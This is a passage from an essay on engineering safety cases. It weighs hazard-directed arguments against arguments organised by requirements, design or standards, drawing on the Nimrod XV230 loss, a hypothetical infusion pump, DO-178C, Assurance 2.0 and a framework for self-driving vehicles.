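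Most of the evidence points to bad execution. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision, and the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave also counts the safety case as only one of seven steps towards the accident. The others include earlier fuel leaks that alarmed nobody, heavier use of an ageing aircraft, and reorganisation and budget cuts at the ministry. The list structure may even have made the problem easier to notice, because anyone who opened the documents could have counted the unfinished entries more easily than in a long narrative.

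The structure is still partly to blame. A list of hazards lets a tired team finish easily by writing an acceptable word next to each entry. H73 was closed as "Tolerable" without anybody having to explain to a sceptic why a fire there would be rare. Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases more widely for giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and having one entry per hazard encourages this unless somebody ranks them. The Review judged that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident. Nobody can test that, but the history of H73 makes it hard to conclude that the layout of the argument was the main problem.

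### Risks that pass one by one

Limits on individual hazards, as in Kelly and McDermid's pattern, do not limit the total risk. Suppose a regulator accepts a pump that seriously injures at most 2 patients in every 100,000 infusions. The manufacturer sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 for each hazard, and estimates that each of its five hazards injures 0.8 patients in 100,000. Every branch of the argument passes, but if no two hazards injure the same patient, the pump injures 5 × 0.8 = 4 patients in every 100,000 infusions, twice what the regulator accepts.

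This mistake is easy to correct when the estimates exist. The manufacturer can add them up, or divide the regulator's limit among the hazards at the start, which here would give each hazard 0.4.

Shared causes are harder to handle in an argument organised by hazards. Suppose the pump stops in one infusion in 1,000, and its alarm is out of order in one infusion in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the pump stops without an alarm in one infusion in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each kind of failure happens because fluid seeps into the casing and disables the motor and the alarm together. The overall failure rates of the pump and the alarm are the same as before, so neither branch of the argument changes. But the pump now stops without an alarm in about one infusion in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

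On the Nimrod, too, the danger came from proximity. A fuel leak and a hot duct might each have done no harm away from the other. Engineers look for such dangers with zonal hazard analysis, which examines an aircraft compartment by compartment. In British guidance, AAPWG, a working group on ageing aircraft, warns that following the usual standard for aircraft safety assessment may not be enough, because the standard does not fully bring out the risks in each zone. The group expects aircraft that have changed use or been in service for some time to need a zonal analysis of the whole aircraft. XV230 had been in service since 1969 and had acquired new equipment since then.

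The nuclear industry also looks for combinations of hazards. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has required site operators to improve how they screen and analyse combined hazards, including fire. In safety documents for a reactor, GE Vernova assesses internal hazards such as fire and flooding individually, but also uses methods for combinations and for "cliff-edges", where slightly worse conditions cause a much worse outcome.

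These methods answer part of the objection. A hazard list can include an interaction once somebody has noticed it, as in the entry for H73. But analysts can't examine every combination. Fifty hazards make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so analysts have to dismiss most of them quickly and may dismiss one that matters.

People are a shared cause too. The same project team judged all the hazards that BAE Systems had left open, so the team's belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" could weaken all those judgements at once. The objection therefore succeeds against an argument that has only one branch per hazard. To claim that the whole system is safe, an author also needs claims that apply across the branches, about the total risk, common causes and the people who did the analysis.

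### What a list of dangers leaves unexplained

*Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* (Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, 2003), a paper for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, criticises safety cases in Britain's hazardous industries for explaining what could go wrong with a machine but not why its designers expect it to work. It develops ideas from expert advice to the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

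They describe a typical safety case as having three parts: a description of the plant, a description of the safety management system (the company's arrangements for running the plant safely), and a risk assessment. Nearly all the argument is in the risk assessment, and even there the author often describes the controls without showing that they are fit for purpose. Conlin and colleagues judge this against the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, which has six elements:

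- the claim;
- the grounds, which are the facts offered in support;
- the warrant, which explains why those facts support the claim;
- the backing, which is the general knowledge behind the warrant;
- the qualifier, which states how far to rely on the claim;
- the rebuttals, which are circumstances in which the claim might fail.

An argument needs the first four to be sound and the last two to be strong. A hazard log provides mostly grounds. Conlin and colleagues would keep the log and the risk assessment if these strengthen the argument, but think they are unlikely to be enough.

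One of their examples is an oil refinery that uses hydrofluoric acid. The risk assessment starts from the process the company has already chosen, so it doesn't discuss why the company chose that process or which alternatives it rejected. The safety case may therefore cover the valves and alarms in detail without examining the decision that affects safety most.

Their other main example is the organisation itself. Engineers can divide a machine into components and work out how combinations of failures would stop it working, but Conlin and colleagues report that this approach has not succeeded with organisations. They suggest comparing a company with models of best practice and tracking "leading indicators", measurements meant to show how safe an organisation is before it has an accident. They also want the company to give a reasoned explanation of why it chose its safety management system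 over others and why the system suits its activities, which they find more convincing than "we have a procedure for every hazard".

Defenders of hazard-directed arguments can accept much of this. The York engineers also wanted explicit reasoning instead of description, and Conlin and colleagues acknowledge that GSN extends Toulmin's ideas. York first tried to use his model directly but found it too restrictive for real safety cases. In a well-written overdose branch, the author has to explain why the cut-off would stop the motor in time, which is an explanation of the design. The ALARP test should also force the refinery to discuss alternatives to the acid, because a company that could cheaply avoid the acid has not reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

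The defence works well for individual controls but less well for decisions that affect many hazards at once. If the pump's designers decide to run every protection on one processor, the reasons belong in all five branches and may not appear properly in any of them. The Nimrod safety case had a similar gap. Haddon-Cave criticises it for not addressing the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel and high temperatures were close together. An author who had to explain that compartment's design might have struggled to write anything reassuring. But a team willing to write "Tolerable" without good grounds could have written a careless explanation too.

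Conlin and colleagues support their proposal with examples from insurance, air traffic control and medicine, but offer no trial of safety cases written both ways. The objection is still a reason to add an explanation of the design, but a much weaker reason to remove the hazards from the argument.

### Uses that nobody can list

Analysts can't list a system's hazards until somebody has defined what the system is for. The purpose of Hawkins's insulin pump is clear. His top claim covers "routine use", meaning use that follows the user's guide, for conditions named in the treatment guidelines. The hospital pump's purpose is less well defined, because it may deliver many different drugs, including some that do not exist when the manufacturer lists the hazards. The effect of an overdose or an interruption on the patient depends on the drug.

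Even a system built for a definite purpose can acquire others. The Nimrod was built for maritime reconnaissance, but the RAF later refuelled it in the air and used it heavily in operations over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for older military aircraft often covered the aircraft as designed and ignored deterioration and maintenance. An analyst could have written an excellent hazard list for the Nimrod of 1969 that left out the refuelling equipment.

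The usual reply is to limit the claim to stated uses and make sure people keep to them. The training and audits in Hawkins's example are a reasonable way to do this in a hospital. They work less well when a system's value comes from people finding new uses for it. A strict limit would then remove much of the benefit, and a loose one would leave the analysts with no definite task.

Monitoring can help, but Hawkins points out that it works only if developers know what to monitor. A counter can record how often a known component fails, but a new kind of harm will go unrecorded unless someone recognises it as harm and connects it to the system.

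For systems with open-ended uses, I see no good reply that keeps the hazard list as the whole foundation of the argument.

An argument organised by hazards can show that particular hazards are under control, but it cannot support a general claim that the system is safe.

### Hazard logs as paperwork

A hazard log is supposed to change what engineers do, but can easily become something they fill in afterwards. Haddon-Cave found that the ministry routinely paid outside consultants to write safety cases, and that some of the consultants may never have seen the aircraft. They produced long documents partly to justify their invoices. Auditors focused more on whether people had followed the process than on whether the contents were right. At RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

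Lord Cullen, who led the inquiries into Piper Alpha and Ladbroke Grove, had already heard similar complaints about the railways. One former inspector told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, with front-line staff playing a major part in writing them. His remedy for the Nimrod's paperwork was a better hazard-based safety case, since he endorsed advice from York that safety cases for older systems should concentrate on identifying hazards, their causes and their controls, and on deciding which risks need attention first.

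Critics of paperwork disagree about how to reduce it. Conlin and colleagues call it naïve to defend the existing approach on the grounds that writing a safety case involves the workforce. They argue that staff at a plant in an earthquake zone can't replace a seismologist, and that writing the document is largely a one-off exercise. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because a safety case can use a seismologist's knowledge of earthquakes as well as a mechanic's knowledge of which couplings leak.

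Short safety cases also have a drawback. Cullen thought that a railway safety case need not describe how each risk is controlled, as long as it named the methods used and told readers where to find the details. Kelly's warning about diagrams that simply refer readers to the hazard log applies to this kind of document. A short safety case is more likely to be read, but its readers depend on somebody having checked the log, and nobody on the Nimrod project checked it properly.

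This is a fair objection to many real safety cases. But a company can also fill in a list of requirements or design principles without thinking, so the objection isn't specific to hazards.

### Leveson's objection to arguing for safety

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) reserves the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe. Her concern is the confirmation bias that Hawkins's method tries to counter. In a post to a system safety mailing list, Leveson (2014) contrasts safety cases with a process that a regulator requires. She argues that developers who follow the process do not select what to tell the regulator or leave out negative evidence, so confirmation bias does not arise. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, she gives the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees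 write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

She wants more hazard analysis, done with better methods. In her lecture *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, she says that traditional analyses do not provide the information needed to prevent losses in complex systems, and calls for more powerful methods with wider coverage. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she complains that safety work starts too late and concentrates on compliance instead of building safety in. She wants engineers to spend more of their time finding hazards and designing them out, and less of it arguing that they have succeeded. Her criticism therefore applies just as much to safety arguments organised by requirements or by design, and gives no reason to prefer them to arguments organised by hazards.

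Supporters of safety cases reply that a required process also rests on an argument, which usually goes unstated. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes the committee that writes a standard as constructing a generic safety case for a whole class of systems. Kelly (2011) makes a similar point in lecture slides and adds that developers know more about their products than regulators do.

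Leveson still has a point, because a committee has less reason than a manufacturer to want a particular pump approved. But even in a fixed process, somebody has to judge how likely a fire is, and can be too optimistic. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF's own Board of Inquiry named an "overly optimistic" assessment of hazards among the factors in the loss of XV230. That optimism was in the hazard analysis, the part of the work Leveson wants more of.

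### Wilkinson's reply

Peter Wilkinson regulated North Sea oil and gas platforms for the British government after Piper Alpha, and later led the design of Australia's offshore safety authority, so he knows safety cases well and has a stake in their reputation. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review with the same title as Leveson's paper, he disputes her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". He finds no source for it in her paper and says that published North Sea data do not support it.

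The data Wilkinson cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after offshore safety cases became compulsory, so they can't show what changed when the rules did. He acknowledges this, and adds that ordinary injury figures are a poor guide to the risk of a major disaster and that disasters are too rare to provide much data. His reply removes Leveson's evidence that safety cases do harm, but doesn't establish that they prevent accidents.

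He also thinks that she relies too heavily on the Nimrod, which he regards as a seriously flawed example of a safety case regime, and that she gives too little attention to the regulator. British and Australian offshore regulators are supposed to challenge a company's safety case rigorously, precisely because its authors may be biased. This is a good answer to the concern about bias where the regulator is competent and independent, but it is less reassuring where the customer does the checking, as the ministry's project team did for the Nimrod.

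Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that it is hard to provide evidence that something is safe, but says prescriptive rules have the same problem, since they amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe. He also rejects her comparison with American nuclear submarines. One organisation runs that fleet, which has only a few classes of vessel, so detailed rules are practical. Offshore platforms differ in design, equipment and ownership, and he doubts that rule-makers could have kept up with the technology. He thinks most of her recommendations are sensible, but says Britain and Australia had already adopted nearly all of them.

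The most useful evidence in his review comes from a 2003 study of the literature by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the claim that safety case regulations improve the identification and control of hazards, largely because companies have to review their operations systematically, which some had never done before. The findings on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. If Vectra is right, much of the value of a safety case comes from the hazard analysis that companies have to do for it, which is the part that Leveson also values.

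Researchers at York, where much of the method originated, accept that the evidence is poor. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. But they consider confirmation bias a credible concern. They also want to know whether the effort spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere, for example in meeting detailed standards for a particular industry. A direct test would require a company to do the safety work for the same system twice, in different ways, and they think senior managers would be unlikely to pay for it.

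## Organising the argument by claims, requirements or design instead

Authors who find these objections persuasive can organise the argument by what the system should do, how engineers designed it, which standards they followed or how they ran the project, rather than by hazard. Each choice makes some gaps easier to see. But somebody still has to identify the hazards, and the argument still needs a premise that nothing important is missing.

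### Three routes to a justification

In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe three ways to justify a system and draw them as a triangle. They work at Adelard, the firm that developed CAE.

- Behaviour: the author states what the system must do to be safe and shows that it does so. For the hospital pump, one claim might be that it always delivers within 5% of the rate the nurse set.
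- Vulnerabilities: the author looks for known weaknesses, such as a battery that fades with age, and shows that they do not cause a problem.
- Standards: the author shows that the developers complied with accepted standards and guidelines.

A hazard-directed argument is closest to the vulnerability route, but the behaviour route also needs hazards, at an earlier step. Adelard's engineers identify the hazards, then combine and generalise them into "safety properties". A property might be a function, such as shutting down a plant when the temperature passes 500 degrees, or a condition that must always hold, such as keeping aircraft more than two miles apart. The author then argues about the properties and need not mention the hazards again. The completeness premise is now that the properties cover every hazard that matters.

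To guard against omissions, Bishop and colleagues go through eleven attributes of the system, including accuracy, timeliness, reliability, security and usability. Which attributes matter for safety depends on the application. The list is a useful prompt, since "timeliness" might remind the pump's manufacturer that an alarm can sound too late, and "usability" might make somebody think of a nurse hanging the wrong bag. But the paper gives no argument that eleven attributes are enough, and each is so broad that a team could consider it and still miss something.

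A safety case author who argues from compliance with standards relies on a committee to have thought of the dangers, and assumes that the new product has no serious danger outside the committee's experience. Bishop and colleagues think this approach works well in stable fields, where long experience supports best practice, and less well where technology changes fast. Wassyng, Singh and colleagues point out in *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?* that medical device standards often describe how to develop a device instead of what the finished device must achieve. A manufacturer could follow every step of such a standard and still sell an infusion pump that gives overdoses. In their slides on infusion pumps, *Assurance Cases for Model-based Development of Medical Devices*, Ayoub, Kim and colleagues (2012) call a good process "necessary but not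 sufficient".

### Requirements in civil aviation

Aircraft makers deal with hazards first and software afterwards. As Rushby describes it, engineers follow two guides, ARP 4761 on safety assessment and ARP 4754A on development. They work out how each function of the aircraft, such as braking on the runway, could fail and how bad the result would be. From this they derive system requirements for the functions that software will perform. The software team then follows DO-178C, which has 71 objectives, to show that the software correctly implements those requirements. Both ARP guides have newer editions, but the division of labour is the same. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) still refers readers to DO-178C for software and to ARP4761A for safety assessment.

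In the logical form used for the pump, the argument is roughly:

the system requirements ensure safety AND the high-level software requirements correctly represent them AND the code correctly implements the high-level requirements IMPLIES the function is safe

Only the first premise concerns hazards. The software team argues for correctness, and can do so without knowing which accident a given requirement is meant to prevent.

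Rushby reconstructs DO-178C's unstated argument for one step, the review of the high-level requirements. He first concludes that, to "correctly represent" the system requirements, the high-level requirements must include all of them correctly and contain nothing that the system requirements do not call for. The second condition matters because an extra function could do something dangerous that no safety engineer has considered.

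Rushby then compares this claim with the seven objectives that DO-178C sets for the review. The objective that the high-level requirements "comply with" the system requirements matches the first part. The objective that they are "traceable to" the system requirements seems to match the second, judging by its title, but its text describes tracing in the opposite direction, from the system requirements down to the software. If the text is right, this objective repeats the first part and none of the seven clearly rules out extra functions. Rushby presents this as a benefit of writing the argument down, because the attempt exposed the ambiguity, rather than as a fault in DO-178C, which was not written as an argument.

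The remaining five objectives are that the requirements should be accurate and consistent, verifiable, compatible with the target computer and in line with the developers' own standards, and that the algorithms should be accurate. None of these is part of the basic inference. Rushby first treats them as reasons for extra confidence, because a reviewer can't reliably compare two documents if one of them contradicts itself. He later prefers to use them to support either a third premise, that the requirements are fit for purpose, or the evidence from the review.

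His example of the objective about the target computer comes from the Space Shuttle. Engineers wanted a better way to choose which three thrusters to fire, and took the system requirements from simulation code that contained three nested loops. Many months later, somebody discovered that the Shuttle's old computers could not run those loops in the few milliseconds available. The software team could not simply use another method, because the system requirements specified this one. A perfect match between the two documents would have reproduced the mistake.

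The main advantage of this structure is that a reviewer can do much of the completeness check by comparing two finite documents line by line, in both directions. No such procedure exists for the premise that the system requirements ensure safety. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems that software implements. This contrast is partly due to how faults are classified, since software that faithfully carries out a dangerous requirement counts as correct. Even so, it suggests that most of the remaining danger comes from system requirements that don't ensure safety.

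Software developers sometimes find situations that the system requirements don't cover. They must report these to the systems engineers, who decide whether to add requirements. Rushby concludes that a full software argument also needs a claim that the developers reliably notice and report such situations. That claim is about completeness, although this part of the argument was supposed to be only about correctness.

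Gaps can also appear between documents. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (2023) does not cover security threats, which a separate document addresses. Each document can be complete within its own scope while neither clearly covers a danger that involves both safety and security, such as an intruder who disables a backup just before the main system fails.

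### Arguing from the design

An author can also argue from how the system works and how it could fail. Bishop and Bloomfield (1995), in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, applied ideas about software faults to whole industrial plants. In their model, a system is either perfect or contains a fault. A faulty system can run normally until some input triggers the fault and produces an error. The system may then recover, fail safely or fail dangerously. An author can try to block the path to danger at different points:

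- Remove the faults. If a proof showed that the pump's software had none, its software could never produce an error.
- Contain the errors. A cut-off that reliably stops the motor would make a wrong rate harmless, whatever caused it.
- Measure the result. The author treats the pump as a black box and estimates how often it fails dangerously from tests or use in hospitals.

Bishop and Bloomfield allow different arguments for different kinds of fault, for example proof for design faults and spare components for random breakdowns. They point out that the argument is then complete only if it covers every class of fault. A list of five or six fault classes is easier to review than a list of two hundred hazards, but the classes describe only what can be wrong with the pump. If a nurse hangs the wrong bag, the patient gets the wrong drug even though the pump stays in the model's "perfect" state.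 The model can include this accident only if somebody counts the lack of a drug check as a design fault, and to do that they have to think of the accident first.

Sometimes a design argument can rule out a danger altogether. For example, a chemical plant might not hold enough of two chemicals to form a critical explosive mass. Its safety case then doesn't need to list the ways the chemicals could meet. Some AI developers argue similarly that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. The plant's argument covers only that explosion, though, and other hazards there may still kill people.

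Only measurement can count harm from hazards nobody listed. Suppose hospitals use the pump for 150,000 infusions under close observation and no patient suffers a serious injury. If the infusions are independent and typical of future use, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that the rate of serious injury is below about 3 ÷ 150,000, or 2 in 100,000 infusions. An injury from a wrong bag would have counted against the pump even though no analyst had predicted it. But the manufacturer needs this evidence before hospitals have used the pump 150,000 times. Bishop and Bloomfield also warn that a change in the pattern of inputs can radically change the failure rate. The completeness premise is that the observed infusions included every important kind of use, and that somebody recognised each injury and connected it with the pump.

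Most design arguments go through the parts of the system. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues sketch one in *Safety Justification Frameworks* for a nuclear control system with a single computer. They divide the claim that its software performs the required functions into eight smaller claims. For instance, the operating system runs in fixed cycles, it passes sensor readings to the application correctly, its self-tests do not disturb anything else, and the program on the machine matches the source code the engineers analysed. The claims fit together because they are based on a precise model of how the operating system and the application interact.

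Safety is usually harder to divide among a system's parts than a time limit is, because many accidents come from the way parts interact. A system responds within 10 milliseconds if its three stages take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds and the connections between them add no more than 1. But as Rushby points out, nobody can show that an aircraft is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Bishop and colleagues deal with this by adding a claim about hazards at each level of the design. Every design decision can create new hazards, so the safety case's author has to show that the engineers identified and dealt with those as well. The design argument therefore contains several smaller hazard arguments, each with its own list of hazards.

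### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter form of CAE. It limits authors to five kinds of argument step, called blocks, but doesn't tell them to organise the argument by hazards or by anything else.

| Block | What the author does | In a case for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Acceptably safe" becomes "seriously injures at most 2 patients in 100,000 infusions" |
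| Substitution | Replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | The production pump is accurate because the tested prototype was, and the two are alike in every way that affects accuracy |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into narrower ones | The design controls each of the five hazards |
| Calculation | Works out a claim from other claims | The injury rates for the five hazards add up to less than the limit |
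| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | The test report shows that the pump passed its flow-rate tests |

A safety argument can be decomposed by component, function, operating mode, environment or stage of the system's life, among other things. When Rushby reviewed Adelard's earlier list of decompositions, he called the omission of hazards "surprising", because arguments are so commonly decomposed by hazard. He guessed that Adelard might see this as dividing the environment into the threats it poses.

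Assurance 2.0 says more about whether the steps are valid. Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive if possible, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion. An author who argues over a list of hazards or components therefore needs evidence that the list is complete and that the broad claim follows from the same claim about each item. An author who doesn't yet have this evidence can add a side-claim that amounts to "something missing here" and leave it visibly unsupported. For the pump, p₆ would then appear in the diagram as unfinished work, which is much better than making it a GSN assumption, because an assumption looks finished.

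Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same strictness to evidence. In one of their examples, a test report supports the claim that a system "passed N tests". They ask whether an unreliable system could have produced the same report. It could, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if the failures in between are ignored. The claim should be that the system met N demands in a row without failing and that the testers saw no other failures.

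Another proposal, from Bloomfield and Rushby, is to write reusable theories. A theory here is a separate technical account of why some method or type of system works, with its own argument. In the one they sketch for testing, a test campaign is sound if the testers can tell right results from wrong ones, follow a sound procedure, and test the software that people will actually use. The argument also needs a side-claim that nothing else could undermine the campaign. Supporting that claim takes something "akin to hazard analysis", so even an argument about testing needs a list of what could go wrong with the tests.

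With a theory, experts can search for such problems once, carefully, and many projects can use the result. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, even say that standards bodies should deliver theories instead of guidelines. Later readers would then have the reasoning that Rushby had to reconstruct for DO-178C. Any omission in a theory would spread to every project that used it, although publishing the theory gives more people the chance to find the omission. Each author would still have to show that the theory applies to their system.

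The aim is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. Authors may leave some doubts unresolved if they have examined them and judged the risk negligible. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses a case from four perspectives: whether its logic is sound, how probable its claims are, how well it survives challenges, and what risks remain.

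Indefeasibility is a demanding standard for a list of hazards. If a manufacturer has never thought about wrong bags, a single report from a hospital would change the judgement that its pump is safe, so the safety case is not indefeasible, even if everyone who worked on it believed it was. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a case is not indefeasible when there may be doubts its authors don't know about. They propose a thorough, recorded search for defeaters, but an author then has to claim that the search was thorough enough, which is another completeness premise.

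If the steps are deductive and the premises independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each premise to get the confidence in the conclusion. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident in each of the pump's five branches but only 80% confident that the list of hazards is complete. Confidence in the top claim is then 0.99⁵ × 0.8, or about 76%. Even if more testing made all five branches certain, it would rise only to 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such numbers a fairly weak guide, but the manufacturer can use the comparison to see that the next month's work should go into the completeness of the hazard list.

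### A grid for self-driving vehicles

Assurance 2.0 leaves authors free to divide claims as they like, so two teams could produce very different arguments for the same system. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) say that without a standard decomposition it is hard to ensure that a case covers all the relevant safety arguments, and they offer one. The team, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, uses Wayve's AV2.0 system as an example. A single neural network does all the driving in AV2.0, so engineers can't argue separately about perception, planning and control.

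They start from the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replace it with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements. A side-claim states that the requirements are complete and correct. They then divide the argument in three stages:

1. By phase: requirements engineering, verification and validation (testing, in the main), and the period after deployment.
2. By life-cycle stage within each phase, following international standards. Testing, for example, runs from analysing what to test to closing the test cycle. There are fifteen stages in all.
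3. By factor within each stage: people, machines, methods, materials, environment and measurement. The factors come from quality control in manufacturing.

Measurement applies to each of the other five factors, which makes ten parts for each stage and at least 150 for the whole case. Chen and colleagues provide spreadsheets to track these parts, and plan software to turn the spreadsheets into diagrams.

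The grid is useful because an empty cell is easy to notice. A team that fills in the row for test planning has to name the people responsible and show that they are qualified. Nobody on the Nimrod project had to show that the junior person who ran it was qualified. A fixed layout also helps a regulator who reads cases from several companies.

But the grid divides up the company's work, and hazards have no fixed place in it. "Environment" here means the organisation's policies and working conditions, not conditions on the road. Road hazards have to enter the argument through the requirements, so nearly everything depends on the side-claim that the requirements are complete and correct. In the example, a documented review is offered as evidence that the high-level requirements on where and how the car should drive are complete. Hazard-directed arguments usually rely on the same kind of evidence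 for their hazard lists.

The paper presents three of the fifteen worksheets. Hazard analysis appears in only one, on methods used after deployment, where engineers apply STPA to incidents and another hazard analysis to proposed changes. A careful company would also do hazard analysis before deployment, and could record it in the worksheet on methods for requirements engineering. But the grid would look just as full if the company had done the analysis badly. Training is also hard to find. Chen and colleagues include component development in the requirements phase and deal with training data there, although training determines how a learned driver behaves.

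A filled cell can also contain the wrong claim. In the worksheet on people, the row for running the tests repeats the claim from the row above, that the people who set up the test environment are suitable. This is obviously a slip and easy to correct, but it shows how a large form can make an argument look finished, much as a column of "Tolerable" entries did for the Nimrod.

Chen and colleagues say their framework ensures "exhaustive coverage" of safety arguments, but they report no test of this. One test would be to give two teams the same vehicle, let only one use the grid, and have outsiders count the serious dangers each team missed. Until someone runs such a test, the grid is best seen as a way to check that the developers did and documented their work. It may well improve internal completeness, but there is little reason yet to think it improves external completeness.

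### The pump's argument, redrawn

Bishop and colleagues argue that the nuclear control system's specification is adequate and that the system implements it. The manufacturer can use the same two basic claims to organise the hospital pump's argument by requirements. The argument also needs a claim about how hospitals use the pump, because no specification can protect patients from every misuse. The requirements below are invented.

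The top claim is still "the pump is acceptably safe for hospital use". Under it are three claims:

1. **The specification is adequate.** A pump that meets it would be acceptably safe in a hospital that uses the pump as intended.
   - The requirements cover every hazard that matters.
   - The limits in the requirements are strict enough.
2. **The pump meets the specification.**
   - It delivers within 5% of the set rate.
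   - It refuses any rate above the limit for the selected drug.
   - It stops if it detects a bubble above a certain size.
   - It stops if the pressure in the line reaches a certain limit.
   - It sounds an alarm within five seconds of stopping.
   - It has no functions that the specification does not call for.
3. **Hospitals use and maintain the pump as intended.**

Most of the test reports from the old argument can stay. The flow-rate tests, which supported both the overdose and underdose branches, now support one accuracy requirement. Other differences appear when something is wrong with the pump.

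| Problem | In the argument by hazards | In the argument by requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The air detector misses small bubbles | The reader sees at once that air could reach the patient | The reader sees a failed requirement and has to look up why it matters |
| A forgotten service mode switches off the dose limits | Appears only if an analyst thought of it as a cause of overdose | The check for extra functions should find it |
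| For one very strong drug, a 5% error is dangerous | The author of the overdose branch has to say how much is too much | The pump passes its accuracy tests, and the mistake is in claim 1 |
| Fluid in the casing disables the motor and the alarm together | Neither branch need mention it | Neither requirement need mention it |
| A nurse hangs the wrong drug | No branch covers it | The pump can meet every requirement |

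The requirements layout is better at exposing pump behaviour that nobody asked for, and gives engineers precise targets to test. The hazard layout makes it easier to see what each test means for a patient. An argument organised by design would probably be best for the shared casing, since anyone going through the pump part by part would see that the motor and the alarm are in the same place.

None of these layouts can by itself reveal that the wrong bag is missing from the hazard list. If the manufacturer derived the requirements from its five hazards, the requirements omit it too. The requirements layout does at least give the gap a specific place in the argument, because "the requirements cover every hazard that matters" is now a separate claim near the top of the diagram. But almost all the test data is under claim 2, and a busy reviewer may spend most of the time there.

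The manufacturer could support the coverage claim by comparing its requirements with a list that somebody else wrote. The University of Minnesota has published requirements for a generic pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, partly as a reference for people who write and review assurance cases. Any requirement on that list missing from the manufacturer's specification would be worth investigating. The manufacturer still can't leave hazards out, because under the FDA's definition, quoted in *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015), a pump's safety case must show that the pump "adequately addresses hazards associated with its intended use".

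### Mixed structures

Few authors keep strictly to one structure. Kelly's three-branch argument for car brakes was already a mixture. Chowdhury's template for driver-assistance systems begins with a claim that the system "delivers the behaviour required" and does not harm the vehicle's safety. Bishop and colleagues particularly recommend combining routes when a system contains bought-in components. For example, a motor's safety depends on what it will drive, so its supplier can claim only that the motor meets its specification. The manufacturer of a pump that uses the motor then has to show that the motor suits the pump and doesn't interfere with anything else.

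Bishop and colleagues use all three routes to support a single claim, that a nuclear control system's specification is adequate. They would cite the standards its writers followed, use a model of the plant to show directly that the specified system keeps the plant in the required condition, and search separately for hazards, meaning ways the specified system could do harm. This search may find a danger that the standards and the model both left out, though all three kinds of evidence can miss the same danger if the same people produce them.

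Mixing ways of organising an argument can also cause problems. The GSN standard includes an example argument that a control system is safe because the designers have dealt with three hazards and the developers built the software to suitable integrity levels, which are grades of rigour from 1 to 4. Rushby finds this unpersuasive because one branch is about hazards and the other is about a method. Nothing explains how the software affects the hazards, including whether a software fault could cause one.

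Rushby fixes this by moving the software into the hazard branches. The fault tree for a hazard already assumes a limit on how often the software fails, so the claim about the software's integrity level belongs there, as a reason to believe that assumption. This works if the software's job is to control the hazards, but Rushby says the argument would need further changes if the software can also cause them. He also turns the list of hazards into an explicit premise, "the only system hazards are H1, H2, and H3", and requires as evidence a description of the hazard analysis and a reason to believe that the method finds every hazard.

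## What a completeness argument has to show

An author can add "these are the only hazards" to a safety argument in a few seconds. The sentence may even be true and the system still dangerous, because getting from a list of hazards to a safe system takes five premises:

1. Every loss that matters passes through at least one hazard.
2. Every such hazard is on the list.
3. The designers and operators control every hazard on the list.
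4. The controls create no new hazard.
5. The residual risks are acceptable when added together.

If all five are true, the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The hospital pump's five branches and their test reports support only the claim that the manufacturer controls the listed hazards.

### What goes wrong without each premise

Suppose the pump gives so many false alarms that nurses stop hurrying to any alarm, and a patient on another machine dies as a result. If the manufacturer counts as hazards only conditions that can hurt the patient on the pump, even a perfect search for hazards would miss the cause of this death.

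The wrong drug bag is a hazard missing from the list. The Nimrod's hot duct was listed, as H73, but nobody controlled it. If nobody adds up the risks, a manufacturer can keep every hazard within its limit and still injure more patients than the regulator accepts.

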